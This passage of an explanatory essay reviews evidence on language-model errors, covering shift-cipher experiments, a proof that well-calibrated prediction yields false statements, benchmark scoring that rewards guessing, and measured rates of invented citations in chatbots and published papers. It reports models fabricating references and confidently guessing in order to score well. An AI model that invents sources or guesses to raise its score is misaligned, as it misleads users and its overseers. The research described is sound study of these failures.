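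Alexander claimed victory in September 2022, when he thought Imagen had got three scenes right, but he had to withdraw the claim. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reported that by June 2025 GPT-4o had got every scene right on its first attempt. Alexander then made up a harder prompt, for a fox wearing lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. GPT-4o couldn't quite manage it. Alexander compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, though he admitted that he couldn't prove it.

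### Prediction as a job

A record of improvement doesn't explain how a system trained to predict text could come to do anything else. Alexander proposed an explanation in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (February 2026). The journalist Kelsey Piper had explained in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) that next-token prediction is only one stage of training. Some readers objected that the other stages were just layers on top of a predictor, and Alexander argued that this didn't matter.

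He argues that people who call a model "just a next-token predictor" confuse the process that shaped it with what it became. Evolution shaped human brains by selecting for survival and reproduction, yet a person working out a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. He adds that brains also learn by constantly predicting their next sensory input, according to predictive coding, an influential theory in neuroscience. A child may learn addition partly because it helps predict the teacher's next word, but the child has still learned addition.

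His example from inside a model comes from Anthropic researchers who studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which requires tracking how many characters the line already contains. They found that Claude represents this count as a position on a spiral-like curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares it with other quantities by, in effect, rotating the curve. Training for prediction produced this mechanism, but it is a calculation rather than a list of which tokens tend to follow which.

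The evolution analogy shows that training a model to predict doesn't mean it does nothing except predict, which is a common inference. But the analogy doesn't show what a particular model does instead, so the findings from inside the network matter more. Line breaks are an awkward example to use against Bender, because the length of a line is a fact about the form of a text. She could accept everything the researchers found and still say that the model has no access to meaning.

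The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, his response to Alexander's claims about scale. He admitted that GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what such a network could do. But he argued that people use language mainly to express and recognise intentions, while GPT-3 only extrapolated text. He thought this was why nobody used it to answer their email or write a legal brief, though people soon began using language models for such tasks.

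In March 2026, Alexander extended his argument to false statements in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*. He compared a model that invents an answer to a student who guesses in an exam because a blank scores nothing. On this account, models give false answers because training rewarded guessing, and developers can reduce these errors by changing the rewards.

### Repaired, or merely learned?

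Critics answer the whole record by pointing out that a published question can end up in the next model's training data, and a right answer may then show only that the model was trained on the question. This can happen without any cheating, because companies collect much of the web for training. They keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't check.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but thought it had been a stupid one, because a company can always produce extra training examples for a known problem. Those examples would also help with close variants, so a slightly altered question is not a sure test either. He accused Alexander of treating success on five prompts as mastery of a general skill. He then asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, among them a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear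 and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed all four times. Marcus found half a dozen such failures in under an hour and predicted that they would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

Readers had argued over the same objection when GPT-4 passed Marcus's 15 prompts. One was sure that OpenAI had trained on them. Another had reworded a couple and found that GPT-4 did just as well. A third observed that the published posts contained GPT-3's wrong answers, so a system that only copied its training text should have repeated them. But the posts also contained correct answers. Alexander had printed the newer model's correct answers next to the old ones, and Marcus and Davis had explained how to get a table through a doorway.

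Some published prompts still fail, which is better evidence against the objection that companies simply patch whatever critics publish. Marcus wrote in 2022 about asking for a picture of a coffee cup with many holes. Davis (2025) tried it again almost three years later in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, and ChatGPT still drew a cup full of coffee that should have been pouring out. In the same round of tests, it correctly drew a violin with no bridge, which it had got wrong three times out of three the previous November. The programmer Will Keleher asks every new generator for a spider without its left front leg. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, he reports that the 2026 version of ChatGPT's generator removed the wrong leg. The coffee cup and spider prompts would have been easy to patch.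 Their failures also count against Alexander's claim that each flaw goes away within a year or two.

Comparing published questions with new ones of the same difficulty would distinguish a general repair from a learned answer. A model that has only learned the published answers should do worse on the new questions, while a model with a general repair should do about equally well on both. Marcus says GPT-4o does worse on new prompts, but his stage scene has more characters than any prompt in the bet, and most of those characters have the wrong number of parts. GPT-4o succeeded when he tried a prompt closer to the original five, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. This suggests that the difficulty of the new prompts mattered at least as much as their novelty.

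The errors people report also depend on how they search for new questions. Someone who tries 60 prompts on a system that is right 95% of the time should expect about three failures, enough to make the system look bad in a blog post. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) described his results as somewhat cherry-picked for failure and said he had left out about ten correct answers to versions of one story. A list like that can prove that a weakness exists, but to learn whether it is shrinking, someone has to fix the questions in advance and report every result.

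Exams come closer to this, because a teacher writes them for students and marks every answer. In the autumn of 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave GPT-4 an exam he had just written, and reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 74 out of 90, where 50 was enough for an A. GPT-4 can't have memorised the answers, because theLLM was trained before the questions existed. But a few months earlier, *GPT-4 Fails Economics* had reported a score of 4 out of 90 on questions from another professor's exams at the University of Rochester. The two scores don't contradict each other, because the exams and markers were different, but they show how much a verdict on a model can depend on who sets the questions.

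Davis has also tested two models on the same problems. In 2023 he and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote 105 original problems in school and university science and mathematics and gave them to GPT-4, with tools for calculation and code. Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, gave the same set to o1-preview, one of the first models with reasoning training. It did significantly better but was still well short of perfect, and many of its remaining mistakes were on problems that involve spatial reasoning. It might have learned some of the answers from the first report, which was a year old by then, but memorised answers would have helped with the spatial problems as much as with the others. The uneven improvement looks more like a gain in particular abilities, with at least one weakness that nobody had yet repaired.

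## The case that errors follow the statistics of the training text

Marcus and Davis found their examples by trying prompts until some failed, which gives little idea of where a model will fail next. People who hold the training-statistics view try to predict where a model will fail from what was common or rare in its training text.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, made three predictions of this kind and tested them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For the journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), they added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. "Autoregression" means predicting the next word from the words before it. "Embers" is a reply to Bubeck and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence. McCoy and colleagues think traces of the original training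 task remain visible alongside the sparks, which they don't deny.

### Three predictions

McCoy and colleagues reason about language models as biologists often reason about animals, explaining an odd feature by the problem an animal's ancestors had to solve. Humans, for example, are prone to back pain partly because their spines evolved in animals that walked on four legs. For most of its training, a language model learns to predict the next word of internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected word and task frequencies on the internet to affect its accuracy even where frequency should make no difference.

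They tested three factors: how often the task appears in internet text (task frequency), how likely the correct answer is as text (output probability), and how likely the question is as text (input probability).

The prediction about outputs comes from Bayes' rule. A model that picks the most probable output for a given input is in effect picking the output with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

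The first term measures how well the input fits that output, and the second measures how common the output is in general. If a task has only one right answer, the first term should be zero for every other answer, and the second term shouldn't matter. But a neural network's estimates are rarely that precise, so the second term can still affect the answer.

Suppose a model is decoding a message that stands for a sentence containing the word "chanted". In this example, with invented figures, the model rates how well that sentence fits the message at 0.9, and rates the same sentence with "changed" at 0.05. If the "changed" sentence is 100 times as common, multiplying fit by relative frequency gives it a score of 5 against 0.9, and the model gets the message wrong. If the model estimated fit more accurately and rated "changed" at only 0.001, the right sentence would win by 0.9 to 0.1. Models have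 less training on rare tasks, so these should be harder, because the estimates of fit are worse and the model relies more on what is common.

McCoy and colleagues expected input probability to matter less than output probability, because neural networks usually handle new inputs well if they resemble those they were trained on. But input probability had a large effect when models had to give a public figure's birthday, which nobody can work out from the name.

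### A cipher with one rule and 25 versions

Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, going back to *a* after *z*. Internet forums often use a shift of 13, called "rot-13", to hide spoilers and puzzle answers.

In rot-13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". With a shift of 12, it becomes "efmk". Decoding either one means numbering the letters of the alphabet from 1 to 26, subtracting the shift from each letter's number, and adding 26 to any result below 1.

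| Answer | From rot-13 | From rot-12 |
|---|---|---|
| s | f: 6 − 13 + 26 = 19 | e: 5 − 12 + 26 = 19 |
| t | g: 7 − 13 + 26 = 20 | f: 6 − 12 + 26 = 20 |
| a | n: 14 − 13 = 1 | m: 13 − 12 = 1 |
| y | l: 12 − 13 + 26 = 25 | k: 11 − 12 + 26 = 25 |

A program can shift letters by 13 or 12 places with the same line of code, because the shift is a variable. Changing 13 to 12 adds no steps, and the program works the same way whether or not the result is an English word.

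GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers much more accurately when the shift was common in internet text. Rot-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, is over 100 times as common there as rot-12. When McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" in rot-13, it decoded every word, but when they gave it the same sentence in rot-12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Across all 25 shifts, it got at least half the messages right with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in a large sample of web text, and less than 3% with each of the others. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, though its accuracy also jumped at 13.

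To test output probability, they kept the shift at 13 and varied the hidden sentence. The likely sentences came from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the less likely ones, software replaced some words with odd choices that kept the sentence grammatical ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"). The least likely were the odd sentences with their words shuffled ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the least likely.

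Tokenization doesn't easily explain this pattern. The shuffled sentences were harder than the odd ones, even though they contain the same coded words in a different order. The models also did well on a separate spelling test.

The wrong answers were often more familiar than the right ones. In the "chanted" sentence, the correct answer was that some people's names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 wrote "changed". By coincidence, a failure to shift one letter would produce the same error, because "chanted" in rot-13 is "punagrq", and leaving the *g* unshifted gives "changed". But across all such sentences, GPT-4 produced the familiar version more often than the correct one. With a shift of 10, it once decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as "To be or not to be".

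The other tasks gave similar results, though the size of the effect varied a lot.

| GPT-4's task | What varied | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Output probability | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Output probability | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Output probability | 83% | 2% |
| Translating into Pig Latin, a children's word game | Task frequency | 42% | 23% |
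| Encoding in rot-13 | Input probability | 21% | 11% |

In most of these tests, the models had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. McCoy and colleagues defend this by noting that they claim only that some tasks are harder for models than others, not that models can't do the harder ones.

### Writing out the steps

Writing out intermediate steps raised GPT-4's scores, but the model was still more accurate when the answer was a common word. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4 decode seven-letter strings in shift ciphers one letter at a time and then write out the whole word. Its average accuracy over all shifts was 32%, while without the intermediate steps it scored zero on most shifts. In rot-13, it correctly decoded 70% of common words such as "mariner" but 26% of nonsense strings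 such as "xcbrouw".

They also gave GPT-4 the same problem with numbers in place of letters, and it scored close to perfect, so it could do the subtraction. With letters, its accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, where moving one place forward gives the same result as moving 25 back. A person who counted along the alphabet and occasionally miscounted would produce much the same curve, except that GPT-4's accuracy jumped at 13, which requires the longest count. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was using a noisy form of real reasoning, mixed with memorised material and a preference for probable answers.

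The preference is clearest where GPT-4's working and final answer disagree. For example, after working out the letters S, T, A and Z, it might still write "STAY". This can correct a mistake or introduce one. With a shift of 4, GPT-4 got at least one letter wrong in its working but still gave the right final answer for 34 of 100 common words and only 1 of 100 nonsense strings. It worked out every letter correctly but then gave the wrong answer for 7 of the common words and 14 of the nonsense strings.

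### What reasoning training changed

GPT-4 had no reasoning training, so it was unclear whether a model with such training would still make errors of this kind. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested this in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), using o1-preview, the early reasoning model that Davis had also tried.

The effect of task frequency nearly disappeared in the new model. Earlier models had been much better at forming an acronym from the first letters of a list of words than from the second letters, which people rarely do. The new model scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. It also did about equally well at decoding rot-13 and rot-12 when the hidden sentences were likely.

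Scores this high could hide a remaining weakness, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1-preview was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also did worse on rot-12 than on rot-13 again when the ciphers used less likely sentences.

Output probability still had a large effect. On the shift cipher, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely. Reasoning training helped most on this task with the sentences that were already easiest. The error rate fell from 49% with GPT-4 to 8% with o1-preview on the most likely sentences, but only from 87% to 53% on the least likely.

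The length of o1's reasoning showed the same pattern. OpenAI hid the reasoning from users but reported how many tokens it took. On all four tasks in which McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the output, the model tended to use more tokens when the right answer was improbable. It also used far more tokens for rot-12 than for rot-13, and for second-letter than for first-letter acronyms, even though its accuracy was almost the same within each pair. On the three other pairs of common and rare tasks, the lengths barely differed.

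McCoy and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model still generates its working token by token, so the working may be skewed towards likely text. Or, when the model compares several lines of working, it may be more likely to choose one that ends in a plausible sentence.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have rerun the same test set on later models and published the results, so the evidence comes from smaller or looser tests. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, used 25 texts in real English words and 25 in nonsense words. GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training, decoded all of the real-word texts with a shift of 3, 80% with a shift of 6 and 68% with a shift of 9. On nonsense, it scored 28%, 40% and 32%. Musawi and Lu suspect that it had memorised coded versions of English words. That could explain the perfect score with a shift of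 3, the version Julius Caesar used, but it hardly explains the 80% with a shift of 6. If the model makes slips and uses its knowledge of English to correct them, that would explain both scores and the poor results on nonsense.

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, repeatedly treated its decoded nonsense as a possible mistake because it wasn't English, and often ran out of space before giving a final answer. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, also treated the one nonsense message Musawi and Lu gave it as a possible mistake, but decoded it correctly. It then failed all five attempts to encode a nonsense phrase, each time getting a letter wrong or swapping two neighbouring letters.

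Newer models showed a much starker result in a programming test. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 80 problems to solve in Python or JavaScript and in five obscure languages. The best models solved every problem in the two common languages, but the best result in the obscure ones was 11%, even with the full documentation in the prompt.

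But the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and programs in Whitespace consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Scores also didn't closely follow rarity. Sharma and Chopra counted 2,028 public Brainfuck projects and only 86 in Befunge-98, yet the best score was higher in Befunge-98. Unlike rot-13 and rot-12, Python and Brainfuck differ in far more than frequency, so the test supports the training-statistics view less strongly than the size of the gap suggests. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) reports that models working as agents can get around the problem by metaprogramming, or writing programs that produce other programs. McCoy and colleagues had similarly expected that a model able to run code would do well on their tasks.

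In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) used the cipher again to test small models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 families. They showed the models random letters and asked which shift had produced them, a question with no right answer. Every model strongly preferred some shifts to others, as the training-statistics view predicts. But the preferences differed from model to model, which is harder to explain by frequency alone, since companies train their models on much of the same web text.

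### Real ability with predictable errors

On the prediction-only view, GPT-4's failure with rot-12 shows that it had no rule for shifting letters, only familiarity with rot-13. Its near-perfect score on the number version counts against that reading. McCoy and colleagues say the models' ability to decode rot-13 at all is more impressive in light of how they were trained.

People who think errors follow the statistics of the training text disagree with those who expect each error to go away once developers remove its cause. If a preference for likely text comes from the main stage of training, no single repair will remove it. The o1-preview results on output probability fit this view, but the results on task frequency are closer to what the second group would expect.

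However, the claim is easier to confirm than to refute. McCoy and colleagues write that any setting with the predicted difference supports their claim, even if the difference disappears in other settings. A model that gets nearly everything right could therefore still confirm the claim by showing the difference on a few contrived lists. The size of the effect on ordinary tasks matters more, but their experiments weren't meant to measure it.

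The main objection is that people do worse on rare material too. They read likely sentences more easily, and they often do worse on a new task than on a similar one they have practised. McCoy and colleagues accept this but suspect that the effect is weaker in people, who have much more to do than predict words. A person can also hold a rule in mind and apply it to a cipher with any shift. McCoy and colleagues didn't test people on the same tasks, so they present the weaker effect only as a suspicion.

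Later evidence suggests that people and models find some of the same things hard. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with 42 models on everyday reasoning questions. People's accuracy rose by about five percentage points for each standard deviation increase in a model's preference for the right answer, and how common the wording was explained almost none of this. But everyday reasoning, where nobody doubts that people use familiarity, is very different from solving ciphers. McCoy and colleagues thought that people could work through problems explicitly and that models lacked this ability. Reasoning training added roughly that ability, and o1-preview performed almost as well on rare versions of a task as on common ones.

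## Invented citations: why models produce them and whether they are declining

If a model's errors depend on how often something appeared in its training text, references to books and papers should be among the worst affected. A language model has processed millions of references, so it has learned their format well, down to the initials and the volume number. But any particular reference may have appeared only once or twice, and nobody can work out a paper's title from its authors' names.

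Suppose a user asks for the title of a little-known researcher's dissertation, and the model gives the real title a probability of 0.1 and spreads the other 0.9 over thousands of plausible titles. The software has to pick one, so nine times out of ten the user gets a correctly formatted title for a dissertation that doesn't exist.

On the prediction-only view, models produce true statements the same way they produce false ones. Others reply that the model could have written "I don't know", and that developers have in effect trained it not to. The dispute is over whether fabrication comes from prediction itself or from how developers later train and grade models. Kalai and colleagues (three of the four are from OpenAI) give the most detailed answer, attributing fabrication to both.

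### Why good prediction leads to false statements

Kalai and colleagues start by comparing two tasks, writing valid statements and recognising them. In the recognition task, a system is given statements, half of them valid and half errors picked at random, and labels each one. Any language model can do this without further training. It labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and labels it an error otherwise.

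A false statement gets past this threshold only if the model gives it a fairly high probability, and that is also the probability that the model will write it. So a model that accepts many false statements must also produce many. The exact relation is

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in labelling − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid answers. A birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. The last term, δ, compares the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts with how often those statements occur in real text. If a model mislabels 10% of birthday statements and δ is 0.01, at least 18% of its answers about birthdays will be wrong.

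The term δ is a simple measure of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they predicted a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because if δ were large, scaling the probabilities of the accepted statements up or down would reduce the training penalty. A model would make no errors if it answered every question with "I don't know", but it would be terrible at predicting what people write. The errors therefore come from predicting text well, at least where the truth is hard to recognise.

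This has little to do with producing one word at a time, which human speakers also do, as Kalai and colleagues point out. Their proof covers any system fitted to the distribution of a body of text, even if every sentence in that text is true. Kalai and Vempala's earlier proof, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), also does not depend on the transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

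"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also estimates how many errors to expect on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once. Then about 20% of new birthday statements drawn from the same source will be about people whose birthday never appeared in the training text. The model can only guess these birthdays, so a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get Einstein's wrong, because many texts mention it.

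This argument adds a proof to the training-statistics view, but it fits some requests for references better than others. It fits a request for the title of one person's dissertation, which is an arbitrary fact with a single right answer. But any five real papers on a subject would satisfy someone who asks for five, so a model could stick to famous ones that appeared hundreds of times in its training data. The proof doesn't explain why models so often fail to do that.

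### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for models with no training beyond pretraining. They describe a simple program that never hallucinates because it answers only what it can with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know." The program is badly calibrated as a predictor of text, but that wouldn't matter to its users. Post-training could make a chatbot behave somewhat more like this program.

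"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that further training hasn't stopped models from inventing facts because the tests developers use to compare models penalize caution. Of the ten widely used tests the paper covers, nine mark each answer simply right or wrong and give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. The tenth, WildBench, can give "I don't know" partial credit, though perhaps less than it gives a helpful answer with some false details.

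Suppose a model is 30% confident of an answer. If a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess earns 0.3 points on average. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses will score about 30 points and make about 70 false statements, while one that always answers "I don't know" will score zero.

Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions for each question should state a confidence threshold *t*, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess made with confidence *p* then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

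| Stated threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average value of a guess held with 30% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.3 | Guess |
| 25% | 1/3 | 0.3 − 0.7 × 1/3 = 0.07 | Guess |
| 50% | 1 | 0.3 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 | "I don't know" |
| 75% | 3 | 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 | "I don't know" |
| 90% | 9 | 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6.0 | "I don't know" |

(The paper itself gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

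Two of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models show how much a model's willingness to guess affects its error rate. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the older model higher. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would give the older model a score of −51 out of 100 and the newer one −4. Most of the questions the newer model declined were ones it would have got wrong. It didn't know more of the answers than the older model, and more than half of the answers it gave were still false.

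A few months earlier, reasoning training had coincided with a change in the opposite direction. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reported results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The o3 model answered 59% correctly, up from 47% for its predecessor o1, but its hallucination rate rose from 16% to 33%. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both correct and false. We would expect this from the argument about grading if training rewards right answers and treats a wrong answer as no worse than none.

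The second half of the argument calls for caution, partly because it is convenient for an AI company to trace false statements to public tests when the company itself decides what its training rewards. The calculation proves that guessing raises a model's score under plain scoring, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in real chatbots results from such scoring. The two models compared on SimpleQA also differ in more than their readiness to decline. Still, a fall in wrong answers from 75% to 26%, with almost no change in right ones, would be hard to explain if fabrication were simply part of being a language model.

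### What happens inside the network

A model can decline the right questions only if something inside it distinguishes questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many signals, to see which signals accompanied known names and which accompanied unknown ones.

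Across all four categories, the models had one signal that was active almost only for known names and another that was active almost only for unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" triggered the first and the misspelt "Michael Joordan" the second. The Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" counted as known, and an invented "Turquoise Submarine" as unknown. An ordinary-looking name could also trigger the second signal, as happened with a made-up player called Wilson Brown.

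The researchers then changed the signals while the model was answering. When they strengthened the "unknown" signal in the smaller Gemma model, it declined to answer almost every question, even about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" signal led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

These signals were found in a version of Gemma with no post-training, yet they controlled refusals in the chat version. The model had apparently learned to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones during pretraining, and later training taught it to use that distinction when deciding whether to refuse. This counts against the premise that a model produces correct and false answers in the same way, because its internal state differs between the two and the difference affects what it writes.

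However, a model may well recognise a prominent economist's name without having stored the titles of her papers. If asked for one, it would be prone to give a confident false answer.

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, found that references are more complicated than names in this respect. They fed references written by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, back into the model and trained simple classifiers on its internal activity. Given one wrong entry and one right one, a classifier picked out the wrong one 81% to 92% of the time, depending on whether the entry was an author list, title, journal, year or DOI (a paper's permanent identifier). But a classifier trained on one of these parts did little better than chance on the others. Weakening a small set of neurons made the references more accurate, and strengthening them made the references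 worse.

So this model had no single internal signal of fabrication that developers could use to trigger a refusal. The classifiers also worked on finished references, so the model might detect a mistake after writing it even if it could not have avoided it. Checking drafts could therefore help, and many newer systems do this.

### How often models invent references

Researchers began measuring invented references soon after ChatGPT's release, but their methods differed. Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 subjects and checked whether the cited works existed. Chelli and colleagues (2024) asked chatbots, including Google's Bard, to find the studies for existing medical reviews, and counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. Linardon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write reviews of research on mental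 disorders.

| Study | Model | References invented |
|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder, 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 55% |
| Walters and Wilder, 2023 | GPT-4 | 18% |
| Chelli and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | 28.6% |
| Chelli and colleagues, 2024 | Bard | 91.4% |
| Linardon and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | 19.9% |

The fall from 55% to 18% is the cleanest evidence of improvement, because both models did the same task. The other rows don't extend the trend. GPT-4 did ten points worse in the second study than in the first, so the task and the definition can matter as much as a year or two of progress. Linardon and colleagues also found a difference that the training-statistics view predicts. GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, which has a huge literature, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder.

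Smaller models do much worse. Chen and colleagues collected about 108,000 references on 50 computer science subjects from nine open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, all without web search. The best model got every part of a reference right only 10.5% of the time. Author lists were the hardest part, and the citation style made no difference. Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and then dropped sharply, which would be expected if a model starts with the famous papers and runs out of them. The models had to fill in a fixed form for each reference, with no option to answer "I don't know", so the test measured what they could recall, not whether they would have declined to answer.

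Reasoning didn't help these models either. Three of the nine had learned from reasoning written out by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. When asked for five references at a time, one of the three got 4.0% of them completely right, compared with 10.5% for a model of the same size and family without this training. This training differs from the reinforcement learning that produced R1 itself. Reasoning training had nearly closed the gap between common and rare ciphers, which a model can work out from a rule, but a model can't recover by reasoning a title it never stored.

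### What web search changes

A model connected to a search engine doesn't need to remember a title, since it can copy one from the results. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested how well this works by checking the web addresses that ten commercial systems gave as sources. They counted an address as invented if it didn't lead to a page and the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. A real page that vanished before anyone archived it would also count as invented.

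The systems invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of their links. These rates are lower than most of those for references produced without search, but links and references to papers are different things, so the two sets of figures don't form a single trend.

Eight of the systems answered after a simple search and invented 4.8% of their links on average. The other two were research agents, which carry out many searches and write a long report, and their combined rate was 10.7%. Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave about 113 links per question and invented 13.3% of them, or about 15 per report. OpenAI's agent gave about 41 links per question and invented 3.5%, or one or two per report. More searching therefore doesn't necessarily lead to more invented links. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they couldn't see inside either system.

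Search indexes are always slightly out of date, so a system that copies its links from search results should sometimes cite a page that used to exist. The Claude models and OpenAI's agent did this, but all the dead links from four other OpenAI models were invented, which suggests that those models were writing at least some addresses from memory even though they could search. The samples were small, at 300 to 400 links per model.

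Search also does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a made-up answer over admitting failure.

Checking the links afterwards worked better. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that tests whether an address works, and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, gpt-5-nano, called the program but kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged, in some cases for up to 14 rounds.

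This fault is about as close to removable as any error in the dispute, though the fix is a program outside the model. The fix also solves only part of the problem, since a working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. If developers have since built such checks into their products, the rate for a good system at the end of 2026 could be well under 1%.

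### Invented references in published work

The number of invented references in scientific papers was rising fast while models were improving. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and the Social Science Research Network (SSRN), which host preprints (papers posted online before journal review), and from PubMed Central, which holds biomedical papers from journals.

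Zhao and colleagues looked up the title of each reference in two large databases, cleaned up the ones that failed and tried again, and finally searched Google Scholar. Some references still had no match. This also happened before ChatGPT, because references contain misprints and cite obscure reports, and software misreads some of them. The share of unmatched references was fairly steady in all four collections through the end of 2022. They treated that share as ordinary error and counted only the excess over it. For example, if 1.0% of references had no match before 2023 and 1.4% in August 2025, they would estimate that 0.4% were hallucinated.

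| Collection | Estimated share of references hallucinated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Extending the trend to December gave an estimated 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025. This method avoids having to decide whether any particular reference is invented, but it assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their old level. If authors began citing more sources that the databases don't cover, the method would count those references as hallucinations too. However, the excess was larger in fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing, which is hard to explain by gaps in the databases.

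Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones. When an invented reference named a real researcher, that researcher had on average 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references. A system that tends to output names common in its training data would produce this bias.

For *Fabricated citations*, a letter to The Lancet, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of them. One paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked a sample of the cases by hand and confirmed 91% of them.

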